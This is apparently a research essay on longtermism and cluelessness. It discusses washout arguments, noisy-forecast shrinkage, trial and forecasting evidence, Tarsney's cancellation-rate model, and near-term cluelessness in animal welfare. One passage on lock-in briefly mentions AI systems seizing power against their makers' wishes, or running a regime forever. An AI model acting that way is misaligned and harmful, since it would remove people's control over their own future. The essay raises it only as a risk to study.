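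A defender of Moore could reply that a change in who exists need not change how good the future is, because different people might live equally good lives. But the two sets of lives would have to be equally good in total, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

If the unforeseeable effects are symmetric, they cancel in expectation, so someone who defends a short horizon doesn't need the postulate. The effects only make it harder to know how an action turned out. Suppose a good deed has a visible benefit of 10, and its unforeseeable effects form a random walk in steps of 1. After 100 steps, the chance that the deed has done more good than harm is about 84 per cent. After 10,000 steps it is about 54 per cent, and after a million it is barely above 50 per cent, although the deed's expected value is still 10. The bednet donor does need another argument, because hers is a case of complex cluelessness.

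### Are very large effects too unlikely to matter?

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that most decisions have smaller expected far-future effects than longtermists suppose. He grants there may be exceptions, such as tracking asteroids that could hit the Earth.

Thorstad's first argument, which he calls "rapid diminution", concerns the size of long-run effects rather than how they fade over time. Larger effects are usually less likely, and he argues that their probability falls quickly enough to keep the expected value modest. If an action's long-run effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation equivalent to ten lives saved, the chance that they do more good than saving 50 lives is less than one in a million. Outcomes worth trillions of lives then add almost nothing to the expected value. Thorstad doesn't claim that a bell curve is always the right model.

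*The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) illustrates how much an action's expected benefit depends on how quickly the probability of a benefit falls as its size grows. In its example, a $100,000 donation has one chance in a trillion of leading to a trillion extra happy lives, one chance in ten trillion of leading to ten trillion, and so on. Each possibility contributes one expected life, so the total is 5 lives if the future can hold at most 10¹⁶ people and 39 if it can hold 10⁵⁰.

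Suppose the chance of a trillion lives is only one in ten quadrillion, and each tenfold increase in size makes the outcome 20 times less likely. The contributions to the expected number of lives are then 1/10,000, 1/20,000, 1/40,000 and so on, which never add up to more than 1/5,000 of a life, however large the future may be. But if each tenfold increase made the outcome only five times less likely, the contributions would double at every step, and the total would depend almost entirely on the size of the largest possible future.

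Thorstad cites economists' studies of the long-run effects of historical events as evidence that large lasting effects are rare. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, but half a century later researchers found no significant differences between the most and least affected areas in standard measures such as population, poverty and consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

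Other researchers have found effects that seem to last. The African slave trade may have left lower trust and weaker economies in the regions it hit hardest, and the introduction of the plough may have increased the division of labour between men and women. Thorstad answers that there are few such findings and that many of them are controversial. Most of the events also had enormous effects at the time. The slave trade killed and enslaved millions of people, so it isn't an example of a small cause with a large remote effect.

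The bombing studies are good evidence that local economies can recover from damage. They are weaker evidence about an action's total effects, because comparing regions misses any change that affected all of them alike. Thorstad notes that the atomic bombs ended a major war, which changed life in cities that were never bombed. Hiroshima's population also recovered only in size, since most of the people who live there now would not have lived there without the bomb. Greaves's objection to Moore is about differences of this kind.

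### When good and bad possibilities cancel

Thorstad reserves the term "washing out" for his second argument, that possible good and bad effects largely cancel in expectation. A motorist might crash into the future founder of a world government, but might also crash into the founder's chief opponent. More generally, someone who knows nothing about an option's long-run value should start with beliefs that are symmetric around zero. Evidence about the far future is sparse, so considering that evidence should leave those beliefs nearly symmetric.

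He adds several reasons to distrust forecasts of long-run value. Few economists or risk analysts are willing to make forecasts over centuries. Value also depends on many things, including population, health, education and economic growth, so it is harder to predict than the number of malaria deaths a bed-net programme will prevent. Long-run value can be hard to judge even in hindsight. The Roman sack of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, but it is still very hard to say whether for the better.

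The symmetric starting belief is the weak point because it doesn't suit complex cluelessness. Some probability functions in the bednet donor's credal set may give the long-run effects a large positive expected value and others a large negative one, which is not the same as an expected value near zero. Thorstad accepts that complete symmetry may be the wrong assumption in such cases, but holds that imperfect symmetry can still produce a good deal of cancellation.

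Even if an action's possible long-term benefits and harms are almost equally likely, they may not cancel out when the stakes are very high. Suppose an action has a 50.1 per cent chance of adding a trillion good lives and a 49.9 per cent chance of preventing a trillion. Its expected value is still two billion lives. So the argument from cancellation also has to rely on rapid diminution, which would make stakes this high too unlikely to matter.

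### A billion years ahead

Schwitzgebel raises similar worries about effects more than a billion years away. Besides an argument about infinitely many effects, he gives two that apply even if the future is finite. The first is that we are clueless about which present actions would have good effects after so long.

Schwitzgebel constructs a case that human extinction would be good for the distant future, contrary to what most people who think about that future assume. Suppose humanity is almost certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years and to damage the planet in the process. In units chosen to match his ratios, let a year be worth 200 with people and thriving animals, 2 with thriving animals alone, and 1 on a damaged planet. The next billion years are then worth about 1 billion if humanity carries on, but 2 billion if it dies out peacefully now and leaves the other animals thriving.

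With these figures, the result would reverse if humanity had just over a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving the whole billion years. Schwitzgebel expects a reply like this and answers that a gentler, longer-lasting intelligent species might evolve if humans died out.

He also imagines a nuclear war that has a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity but frightens any survivors into being more careful. If their caution lowers the risk of extinction from 2 per cent a century to 1.9 per cent, humanity's chance of surviving the next 10,000 years rises from 13.3 to 14.0 per cent. If it lowers the risk only to 1.95 per cent, the war makes practically no difference to that chance.

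Schwitzgebel uses these examples to show how easily anyone can invent such stories and attach numbers to them, and how little we have to test them against. He is not recommending extinction or war. The examples make his point, since changes too small to measure reverse both conclusions. One way he suggests of representing our ignorance is to treat the good and bad possibilities as exactly balanced, but the examples don't show that they are. They better fit another of his suggestions, that expected-value reasoning breaks down over such periods.

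In his second finite argument, he grants that we can tell which actions tend to help, but argues that the benefit is still negligible. If an action's intended good influence has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each century, its chance of surviving 1,000 years is about one in a thousand. Its chance of surviving a billion years is a decimal point followed by about three million zeros before the first nonzero digit.

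This is geometric discounting at about 0.7 per cent a year, but the rate comes from a hazard instead of pure time preference, so it depends on the hazard staying constant. Schwitzgebel also considers a more generous case, with a 1 per cent chance that, if humanity survives the next 10,000 years, the danger almost disappears and good values become permanent. After that, the action's influence would have only a 1 per cent risk of ending in each million years, and about a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. Including the initial 1 per cent lowers that chance to about one in 2.3 million.

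One in 2.3 million is small, but it is vastly larger than the first answer, and the entire difference comes from allowing a 1 per cent chance of a safer future. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how confident we can be that no present action will influence a lock-in event, after which the world would stay in much the same condition for a very long time.

Schwitzgebel doesn't extend his scepticism to the next thousand years. He thinks that a nuclear war would probably be bad over that period, and that climate change and risks from AI deserve attention partly for their effects in 600 years. He says we should stop giving the future any weight beyond some point between a thousand and a billion years from now. His arguments therefore don't support a horizon of 20 or 50 years.

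### How a noisy forecast shrinks

An analyst may have a forecast that contains some information and some error. Bayesian statistics gives a rule for combining it with her prior, which is what she believed before seeing the forecast. The less reliable the forecast, the closer her final estimate should stay to the prior.

Suppose her prior is a bell curve centred on zero. Its variance, V, measures how widely she thinks the true effects of such actions are spread. The forecast for year t equals the true effect plus random noise, and the variance of that noise, N(t), grows with t. Her best estimate is then

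estimate for year t = forecast for year t × V / (V + N(t))

If the noise N(t) is small relative to V, the analyst barely reduces the forecast. When N(t) equals V, she halves it, and when N(t) is nine times V, she keeps only a tenth, so a forecast of 100 lives saved becomes an estimate of 10. Thorstad gives the same formula as one way to make his argument about unreliable forecasts precise. The fraction she keeps works like a discount function, even though she cares equally about every year.

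Steadily growing noise reduces the weight of the far future much less than a constant hazard does, because a constant hazard discounts geometrically. If the noise grows by the same amount each year and reaches V after 62 years, the weight is one half in year 62 and still about 6 per cent in year 1,000. A geometric discount that also reached one half in year 62 would leave about 0.0015 per cent by year 1,000.

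### Evidence from eight trials

In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, David Bernard tried to measure how fast the noise grows, using a model by Duncan Webb. His data came from eight randomised trials in Colombia, India, Kenya, Mexico, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Uganda. The trials tested programmes including cash transfers, psychotherapy and treatment for intestinal worms, and researchers followed the participants for 5 to 20 years.

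For each trial, Bernard and his co-authors hid the later results and predicted them from the earlier ones. To predict a programme's effect on income after ten years, for example, they could use other data to see how people's circumstances in the first few years relate to their income in the tenth, then apply that relationship to the trial's early results. They expressed all effects in standard deviations to compare effects on income with effects on outcomes such as weight.

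The predictions were on average 0.047 standard deviations too pessimistic, so Bernard corrected for this before measuring the squared errors. Some outcomes are harder to predict than others, which could distort a comparison between short and long forecasts, so his preferred analysis compared forecasts of the same result over different periods, such as predictions of a ten-year effect from two years of data and from six. The squared error grew by 0.0009 a year. The variance of the true effects, which he used for the prior, was 0.054, so at that rate the noise equals the variance after about 60 years.

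Extending this line far beyond the data gives the time until a given fraction of the forecast survives:

| Assumption about the noise | Years until 10% survives | Years until 1% survives |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, comparing forecasts of the same result | 561 | 6,168 |
| The same, at the upper end of the uncertainty | 158 | 1,735 |
| Steady growth, comparing all forecasts together | 187 | 2,047 |
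| The same, at the upper end of the uncertainty | 84 | 923 |
| Growth that speeds up | 68 | 337 |
| Growth that slows down | 13,276 | 484,318 |

The two extremes, 68 and 13,276 years, come from Bernard's assumptions that noise grows with the 3/2 power or the 2/3 power of time, not from the trials. He had too little data to estimate the curve. Among the cases with steady growth, the range is 84 to 561 years.

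The total depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose an action is forecast to produce a benefit of 1 a year forever. With steady growth at Bernard's preferred rate, the shrunken benefits add up to about 180 over the first thousand years and about 600 over the first million, and the total keeps rising without limit. If the growth speeds up as in the 68-year case, the total never reaches 40. The same starting figures can therefore make distant benefits dominate the total or almost disappear, and 20 years of data aren't enough to determine which is right.

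The data don't establish that the noise grows, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the preferred estimate runs from a fall of 0.0013 a year to a rise of 0.0031. Bernard rules out a fall on his own judgement that it is implausible, which most people would share.

### Should the prior change with time too?

The calculation holds the variance of the prior fixed, and Bernard acknowledges that this may be wrong. An analyst who has seen no evidence may be more uncertain about an action's effects in 500 years than about its effects next year. If the prior's variance grows as fast as the noise, the forecast's weight stays constant. At year 561 in the preferred case, the noise is nine times the prior's original variance. If the prior's variance had also grown tenfold by then, the analyst would give the forecast a weight of 53 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

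A reader of Bernard's report argued that the prior's variance should fall with time instead, because an action can make far more difference in ten years than in ten million. The forecast would then shrink even faster. This parallels the disagreement between Moore and Greaves. If effects fade like ripples, the prior should narrow with time, whereas Greaves's account of how one delay changes later generations suggests that it should widen.

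Another weakness of the formula is that a forecast can have large errors and still need no shrinking. Someone who predicts 3.5 for the roll of a fair die will be wrong by at least 1.5 two-thirds of the time, but moving the prediction towards zero would make it worse. The formula treats the error as noise in the forecast, but over several centuries much of it would presumably come from chance in the outcome. Squared errors alone don't distinguish the two, so Bernard's method may shrink some forecasts too much.

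He mentions other limits. Researchers may be more likely to continue a trial if its early effects were large, so these eight may be unusually predictable. A prior centred on zero suits an intervention picked at random, but not one chosen because it looked promising. Evidence about cash grants also may not apply to attempts to prevent extinction.

### Forecasts that people made decades ago

Tests of long-range forecasts are rare. In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Lukeprog examined past forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them. Many forecasters made predictions too vague to score, and few said how confident they were. Even a precise prediction is hard to check if nobody has kept the relevant records.

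*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) draws on better data. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked forecasters how likely certain countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances that certain borders would change or regions would break away. By 2022, all of these forecasts could be scored.

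The score was the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. Events to which specialists gave a probability above 50 per cent failed to happen 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others, so the specialists were not simply predicting danger everywhere.

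On borders, specialists had no significant advantage, with an average score of 0.097 compared with 0.092 for the rest. Errors on borders also grew about two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast. At 25 years, the border forecasts scored about 0.15. Someone who knew in advance that 9 of the 40 possible changes would happen, but not which, could have scored about 0.17 by giving each the same probability. The forecasters didn't know how many changes would happen, so their score is a real but modest achievement.

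Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading too much into the results. They chose slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a fair chance, and the period turned out to be fairly calm. The sample was also small (13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997), and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Still, the study counts against the view that forecasting 25 years ahead is always hopeless. It also suggests that accuracy declines at different rates for different subjects, so a horizon that suits forecasts of nuclear proliferation may be too long for forecasts of borders.

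Forecasters may also score well despite a poor grasp of rare disasters. In 1997, specialists on nuclear weapons put the probability of one being used in combat within 25 years at 11 per cent on average, while the other forecasters put it at 18 per cent. The specialists scored better because nobody used one, but they would have scored worse if someone had. A single outcome can't show which probability was more reasonable. There is even less evidence about the accuracy of forecasts over centuries or millennia, and Thorstad knows of no tests at that scale outside a few narrow areas of science.

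### Predicting the world or predicting a difference

All of Tetlock's questions were about the state of the world, but someone choosing an action needs to know what difference the action will make. An official considering sanctions against Pakistan wants to know how much they would lower the chance of a nuclear test, and she can't learn this from a good estimate of the overall chance. Tetlock's forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so a policy that lowered the chance from 34 to 31 per cent would not have changed their answers.

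Being able to predict what will happen doesn't guarantee being able to predict an action's effects, or vice versa. Astronomers are confident that the Sun will still exist in a billion years, but this doesn't help a donor foresee the effects of her gift. A trial can show that a vaccine halves the risk of a disease even if nobody can predict how many people will catch it next winter.

Predictions about the difference an action makes are also harder to check. A researcher can score a forecast about Pakistan just by waiting, but to score one about the effect of sanctions, she would need to know what would have happened without them. Tetlock and colleagues did rescore their data as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, but they were testing whether the specialists' advantage depended on how history happened to go, not whether specialists could predict the results of a policy.

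A randomised trial avoids this problem by including a control group, which makes Bernard's data more relevant to a donor than Tetlock's, although Bernard's cover a shorter period. The longest of his eight trials followed a deworming programme in Kenya for 20 years, with four rounds of surveys after the treatment. Droughts, elections and economic growth affected treated and untreated people alike, so a lasting difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance is good evidence of an effect. Researchers can therefore see whether an early gain grows, persists or fades without having to forecast conditions in Kenya.

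But a trial measures only the average difference between its groups on the outcomes that researchers choose to record. If treatment also protects neighbours in the control group from infection, the comparison understates the benefit. If the programme changes national politics, the change affects both groups, so the comparison doesn't detect it. The trial also doesn't follow people outside those groups whose lives the programme alters. Twenty years is also short for the effects that left the bednet donor clueless. A small child saved by a net would only just be old enough to have children, and most of the change in population would still be to come.

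## Can the far future still outweigh the near term?

Longtermists can accept that nobody knows how giving someone a bednet today will affect the world in 2226. Their view requires only that some actions have large, foreseeable effects on the far future, and they can advise donors to choose those instead. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that in the decisions they consider most important, such as how a society or a philanthropist should spend money meant to do good, the best options do far more good after the next hundred years or so than during them.

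### How many lives are at stake?

If humanity lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, and there are ten billion lives a century, there will be 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) future lives. The total could reach 10²⁷ if people settled the Solar System, and 10³⁶ if they settled the whole Milky Way. Conscious digital minds, if they are possible, would raise these figures further.

The largest scenarios dominate the expected number of future lives. A 50 per cent chance that humanity dies out tomorrow only halves that number. But if someone who expects 10¹⁴ lives comes to think there is a 1 per cent chance of 10¹⁸, her expected number rises about a hundredfold. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. They also consider lower estimates of 10¹⁸, which requires only a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, and 10¹⁴, which rules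 out space settlement and digital minds.

For the near term, "The Case for Strong Longtermism" assumes that bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, leaving out the nets' later effects. It compares this with three ways of preventing a catastrophe, one of which concerns artificial intelligence (AI). It assumes at least a 0.1 per cent chance that AI systems far more capable than humans will cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1 per cent of these catastrophes. Spending $1 billion would then lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, and spending $100 would lower it by one in a trillion. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, $100 would save 100 lives in expectation.

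| Lives saved per $100, in expectation | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the smallest estimate of the future, only AI safety outperforms bed nets, by a factor of 4,000, but the evidence for the AI figures is the weakest of the three. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard data on what AI safety work achieves, whereas astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits.

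They also say that their argument depends on how little anyone was spending on these problems when they wrote, and they aren't sure it would hold if the world devoted a tenth of its income to them. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney likewise hold that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and reach no firm conclusion on whether a more expansive form is true.

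The comparison also assumes that a life counts equally no matter when someone lives it. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument.

### Why lock-in is an exception

The forecasts in the previous section generally became less accurate over longer periods. Greaves and MacAskill accept that many effects wash out, but they make an exception for the effects of actions that change which lasting state the world enters. They call a state persistent if the world, once in it, can be expected to stay there for an extremely long time. Entering such a state is a lock-in event.

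Human extinction is the clearest example of an event whose effects can be predicted far into the future. If humanity dies out in 2050, a forecaster needs to know only whether humans are likely to evolve again to predict whether there will be any people in 12,050. Her forecast for that year is nearly as reliable as her forecast for 2060. Most of the uncertainty is about whether extinction happens in 2050, which is a question about the next few decades. By contrast, to predict how a new tax will affect people in 10,000 years, she would have to trace its influence through hundreds of later governments.

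An action's effect is the difference between the future with it and the future without it, so it affects the far future only if that difference lasts. If humanity avoids extinction in 2050 but dies out in 2100, the rescue gains only fifty years. Similarly, a campaign that wins a legal right that parliament would have granted ten years later changes only those ten years.

For the far future to outweigh the near term, an action's effects must be important as well as lasting. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, points out that an object buried deep underground may stay there for a million years without making any important difference. He suspects that preventing extinction has longer-lasting effects than reforming institutions or values, because later people can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if we fail.

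Greaves and MacAskill also describe lock-in without extinction. An authoritarian government that was the first to build extremely capable AI might use it to crush all opposition. Its leader could then hand power to an AI system designed to pursue his goals for ever. Software can be copied and doesn't grow old, so this regime might last as long as civilisation does. AI systems might also seize power against their makers' wishes. Since a large population could exist either way, preventing these outcomes would matter even to someone who sees no loss in people never being born. But it is less certain that such a regime would last than that extinction would, because nobody has ever observed such a regime.

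### Tarsney's model

Whether the far future outweighs the near term depends partly on how long a difference lasts. Tarsney compares two ways for a foundation to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health programmes in poor countries would gain 10,000 QALYs, which he counts as one unit of value. The foundation could instead try to prevent human extinction, for example by funding research on new pandemics. He counts the benefits of this option only from the year 3022, a thousand years after he was writing.

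Its expected value is

p × ∫ v(t)·exp(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the chance that humanity survives until 3022, and v(t) is how much better the world is with a civilisation than without one, t years after that. The cancellation rate r is the yearly rate of events after which it no longer matters whether humanity survived until 3022. For example, a later war might destroy the civilisation that the money saved, or, if humans had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved to replace them.

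The term exp(−rt) is the chance that no such event has happened by time t, and the integral adds up the value of all the years after 3022. Like any constant hazard rate, the cancellation rate acts as a geometric discount rate.

He deliberately chooses a very low value for p. He assumes that if everyone in the world worked only on survival for a thousand years, they could raise humanity's chance of surviving by at least one percentage point. That would take about 10¹⁶ hours of work. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, and their proportional share of the percentage point gives p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one chance in 50 trillion.

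### Staying on Earth or settling the stars

Tarsney works out two versions of the model. In one, humanity never leaves the Earth, and each year of civilisation is worth 6 billion QALYs, or 600,000 units. Multiplying by p gives 0.000000012 units a year. To match the single unit from the health programmes, the difference would have to last about 83 million years on average. Work to prevent extinction does less good than the programmes unless the cancellation rate is below about 0.000000012 a year. Tarsney thinks this condition is extremely demanding, since the yearly chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth may alone be higher. Even with no cancelling events, the extinction work would be worth only 6 units, because he assumes life on Earth ends after another 500 million years.

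In his other version, people start settling other stars in 3022 and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people. The volume they have reached grows with the cube of time, so the number of stars does too, until they reach the edge of the Milky Way and stars become scarcer. The extinction work is now better if the cancellation rate is below about 0.000135 a year, more than 11,000 times the limit for an Earthbound civilisation.

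The last two columns give the value of the extinction work, compared with 1 for the health programmes:

| Yearly cancellation rate | Average time until cancellation | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
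| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

If people stay on Earth, a cancellation rate ten times lower makes work to prevent extinction ten times as valuable, up to a limit set by the planet's lifetime. If they settle other star systems, the same reduction can make the work 10,000 times as valuable, because its effect lasts ten times as long and people reach a thousand times as many stars.

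A small change in the rate of cancelling events can therefore reverse the ranking. If the chance of such an event after 3022 is 2 per cent a century, the extinction work is worth a fifth as much as the health programmes, but if the chance is 1 per cent, the extinction work is worth more than three times as much. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between these two figures for a civilisation thousands of years from now.

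The best horizon also depends on the rate. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, 99 per cent of the value comes in the first million years after 3022, so a cut-off at the end of that period would exclude almost none of it, while a cut-off at 3022 would exclude all of it. Tarsney suggests that longtermists may need to think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

The result is just as sensitive to p. Tarsney cites an estimate by Todd that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which implies a p of one in ten million for $1 million. With that figure, the extinction work outweighs the near-term option at any cancellation rate below 6 per cent a year, even if humanity stays on Earth, so the result doesn't depend on civilisation lasting for millions of years.

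### Tiny chances of enormous value

Someone who doesn't know the cancellation rate should average over the possibilities. As with uncertain discount rates, the lowest rates dominate the average. Suppose she gives humanity a 1 in 1,000 chance of settling the stars and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the cancellation rate is one in a million a year or lower. The extinction work would be worth at least 47 million units if both happened, and the chance of that is one in a million, so this possibility alone adds at least 47 units to the work's expected value. The work therefore easily beats the health programmes, even if it is worth almost nothing in every other case.

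Tarsney also considers a future in which computers powered by each star run the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy human lives at a time. He gives this a chance of at least one in a million if humanity settles the stars. Together with faster travel and a low cancellation rate, this possibility brings the expected value of the extinction work to at least 160 billion units. An anonymous reviewer of his paper thought the probability of such a future might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney considers this overconfident because the technologies appear feasible.

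He is uneasy about his own result, though. The 47 units depend on a future with a one-in-a-million probability and on a one-in-50-trillion chance that the money makes the difference. The probability of both is one in 50 quintillion, so the foundation would almost certainly give up 10,000 years of healthy life and get nothing in return.

To see how much a choice depends on tiny probabilities, Tarsney suggests removing the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and recalculating. On his cautious assumptions, ignoring outcomes with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ or less might be enough to change the choice. On more hopeful assumptions that he also finds reasonable, the cutoff might have to be 10⁻⁸ or higher. He concludes that longtermism holds up if we simply maximise expected value, but that it may require what he calls fanaticism about tiny probabilities.

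Greaves and MacAskill think one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail is that it is fanatical, relying on tiny chances of enormous benefits. They reply that the chances are larger when a whole society acts. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and point out that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet on a bicycle ride with a smaller, one-in-a-million risk of death. They are less sure about a single donor whose $10,000 changes the odds by one in ten billion.

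However, it would be odd if 100,000 donors were each right to refuse to give $10,000 when their combined $1 billion would be well spent. The reply works if the estimate for AI safety is roughly right. But that estimate implies each dollar is 500,000 times as effective as Tarsney assumes, and nobody has measured either figure.

### Knowing which action helps

These calculations assume that the money makes extinction less likely. Tarsney points out that p is a difference between two probabilities and can be negative. If the foundation's money makes extinction more likely, a larger or longer-lasting future makes the donation worse.

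Greaves suggested that donors who are clueless about the overall effects of bednets might do better to aim at the long term directly. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, replies that this is not a promising way to avoid complex cluelessness. He argues that the effects of serious attempts to improve the long-term future are hard to predict for systematic reasons, which makes these attempts prone to backfire. We can be sure that an outcome would be terrible and still not know which available action would make it less likely.

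Almost everyone agrees, for example, that a nuclear war would be a disaster, but people have argued for decades about whether a country makes one less likely by keeping its nuclear weapons or by giving them up. Fewer warheads mean fewer chances of an accidental launch, but a rival may be less afraid to start a war. Similarly, scientists who study how a virus could become more infectious may help others prepare a vaccine, but the virus may escape from the laboratory, or someone may use the published results to make a weapon.

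Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to say that work on AI safety is as likely to backfire as to succeed. Even if they are right, a donor still has to compare how much good success would do with how much harm backfiring would do. The worry about backfiring is much weaker for asteroid searches, since finding an asteroid does not send it towards the Earth. But by their figures, funding these searches does more good than funding bednets only if the future holds at least about 10¹⁷ lives, roughly a thousand times their smallest estimate.

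A donor who doesn't know which action helps could pay for research to find out, or invest the money until somebody does. Greaves and MacAskill argue that these options make their view very hard to refute. A critic would have to show that nothing we can do now would make a worthwhile difference to the far future, and that we are almost certain never to find anything that would. This is a strong point, but research can itself do harm, as in the pathogen example, and investment helps only if the people who later control the fund use it well.

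Preventing extinction might also do less good than it seems. Tarsney considers the possibility that civilisations drift between good and bad periods that balance out over the long run, though he thinks an exact balance would be an unlikely coincidence. But a donor with a credal set, meaning a set of probability functions instead of just one, may have no single estimate of how good the future will be. Her set may include functions on which the future is bad overall in expectation.

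### What nobody has thought of

Greaves and MacAskill imagine altruists in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. Bringing forward the scientific revolution may have been the most valuable thing they could have done, but they would hardly have thought of it. They might instead have supported spreading Christianity by force. We may be missing something equally important today.

Greaves and MacAskill don't think this requires a new way of making decisions. A donor can add a catch-all possibility to her calculation, covering everything she hasn't thought of, and maximise expected value as before. They also don't think any plausible imprecision in her beliefs defeats their argument. In their view, no reasonable credal set includes a probability function on which AI safety work saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. They admit this is less clear than the corresponding claim about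 a single probability function.

Kollin and colleagues draw a different lesson, which is that unawareness is a reason to have a wider credal set. The catch-all needs a value as well as a probability, and the donor has little basis for choosing one. Suppose that, counting only the effects she has thought of, a programme lowers the risk of extinction by between one and three in a billion, depending on the probability function. The programme is then robustly beneficial, as long as survival is good. If the effects she hasn't thought of could change the risk by up to two in a billion in either direction, the total ranges from a reduction of five in a billion to an increase of one in a billion, and she is clueless. (These figures are invented.)

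A larger future does not help her. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the programme's expected effect ranges from 500,000 lives saved to 100,000 lost. With 10²⁴, both figures are ten billion times as large, but the expected effect could still be either a gain or a loss.

If the unknown effects could change the risk by only half of one in a billion, the programme would still be robustly beneficial. The disagreement is therefore about how large the unknown effects might be compared with the known ones. Greaves and MacAskill judge which credal sets are reasonable but give no calculation to support that judgement. Their own example of the medieval altruists is evidence against it, because what those altruists had missed mattered more than anything they had considered. Tarsney uses precise probabilities throughout and suspects that longtermism may be harder to defend without them.

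## Are near-term effects really easier to judge as good or bad?

A donor who is clueless about the far future might decide to ignore it and help people or animals now. This solves her problem only if she can tell whether her help does good in the near term. She can for some actions, but for others it is unclear whether the effects are good or bad even over the first few years, and in one case over the first few minutes.

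### Why nearer effects should be easier

Suppose a charity distributes bednets in some districts this year and in others next year. Within months, it can compare malaria cases in the two groups. If the nets tear too easily, the staff can buy better ones, and if the programme fails altogether, they can stop with most of the budget unspent. They can also learn from earlier programmes. The chain of causes is short, since a net keeps mosquitoes off a sleeping child, who is then less likely to catch malaria. Someone who spends money in 2026 to improve the world of 2226 cannot check the results or correct a mistake.

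DiGiovanni (2025) agrees in *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare* that we are clueless about our long-run impact, and that reducing animal suffering soon is much more tractable. But he argues that anyone who gives up on the far future for this reason should hold near-term work to the same standards, and that many efforts to help animals may not meet them. He doesn't claim expertise in animal welfare, and he offers most of his examples as illustrations.

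### A reform that helps chickens

One of his examples is a campaign to make farms treat chickens better. The reform raises the price of chicken and eggs, so some people eat other things instead. If they switch to beef or pork, fewer animals suffer, because a cow or a pig provides far more meat than a chicken. If they switch to fish or shrimp, many more animals may suffer.

Suppose a donor has read the research on prices and still can't estimate either effect closely. She thinks the reform might cut each chicken's suffering by anything from 5 to 30 per cent. For every year of chicken suffering it affects, it might also add between 0.005 and 0.25 years of suffering among farmed fish and shrimp. (The upper figure is high partly because farmed fish spend much longer in captivity than chickens.) Subtracting the added suffering from the cut gives the net effect, as a percentage of the chickens'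 original suffering:

| Cut in chicken suffering | Fish and shrimp add 0.5% | Fish and shrimp add 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29.5% less suffering | 5% less suffering |
| 5% | 4.5% less suffering | 20% more suffering |

Three of the four combinations favour the reform. If the donor treated every value in each range as equally likely, and the two quantities as independent, she would expect a net reduction of just under 5 per cent and put the chance of net harm at about one in three. DiGiovanni objects that she has no better reason to spread her probabilities evenly than to lean towards one end, and that the answer depends on her choice. If her credal set includes probability functions that lean far enough towards the harmful combination, the reform isn't robustly beneficial and she is clueless about it.

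Better evidence might resolve this cluelessness. If studies of shoppers showed that the added suffering is always below 5 per cent, the reform would do good on every combination, and DiGiovanni is not sure that such evidence is out of reach. The calculation also counts a year of a shrimp's suffering the same as a year of a chicken's. Someone who gave fish and shrimp suffering less than a fifth as much weight as chicken suffering would support the reform throughout the ranges, but studies of shoppers can't establish the right weight.

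### Other ways for help to backfire

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Small animal replacement problem* (2018) describes the worry that people who stop eating large animals may eat more small ones. Gould's *Five insights from farm animal economics* (2025) gives an example from Denmark, which plans a carbon tax on farming cows, sheep and pigs. When Aarhus tested a similar tax in 2022, beef purchases fell by 40 per cent, while demand for chicken and pork rose. About 190 chickens provide as much meat as one cow, so if chicken replaces even 1 per cent of the lost beef, more animals die than before.

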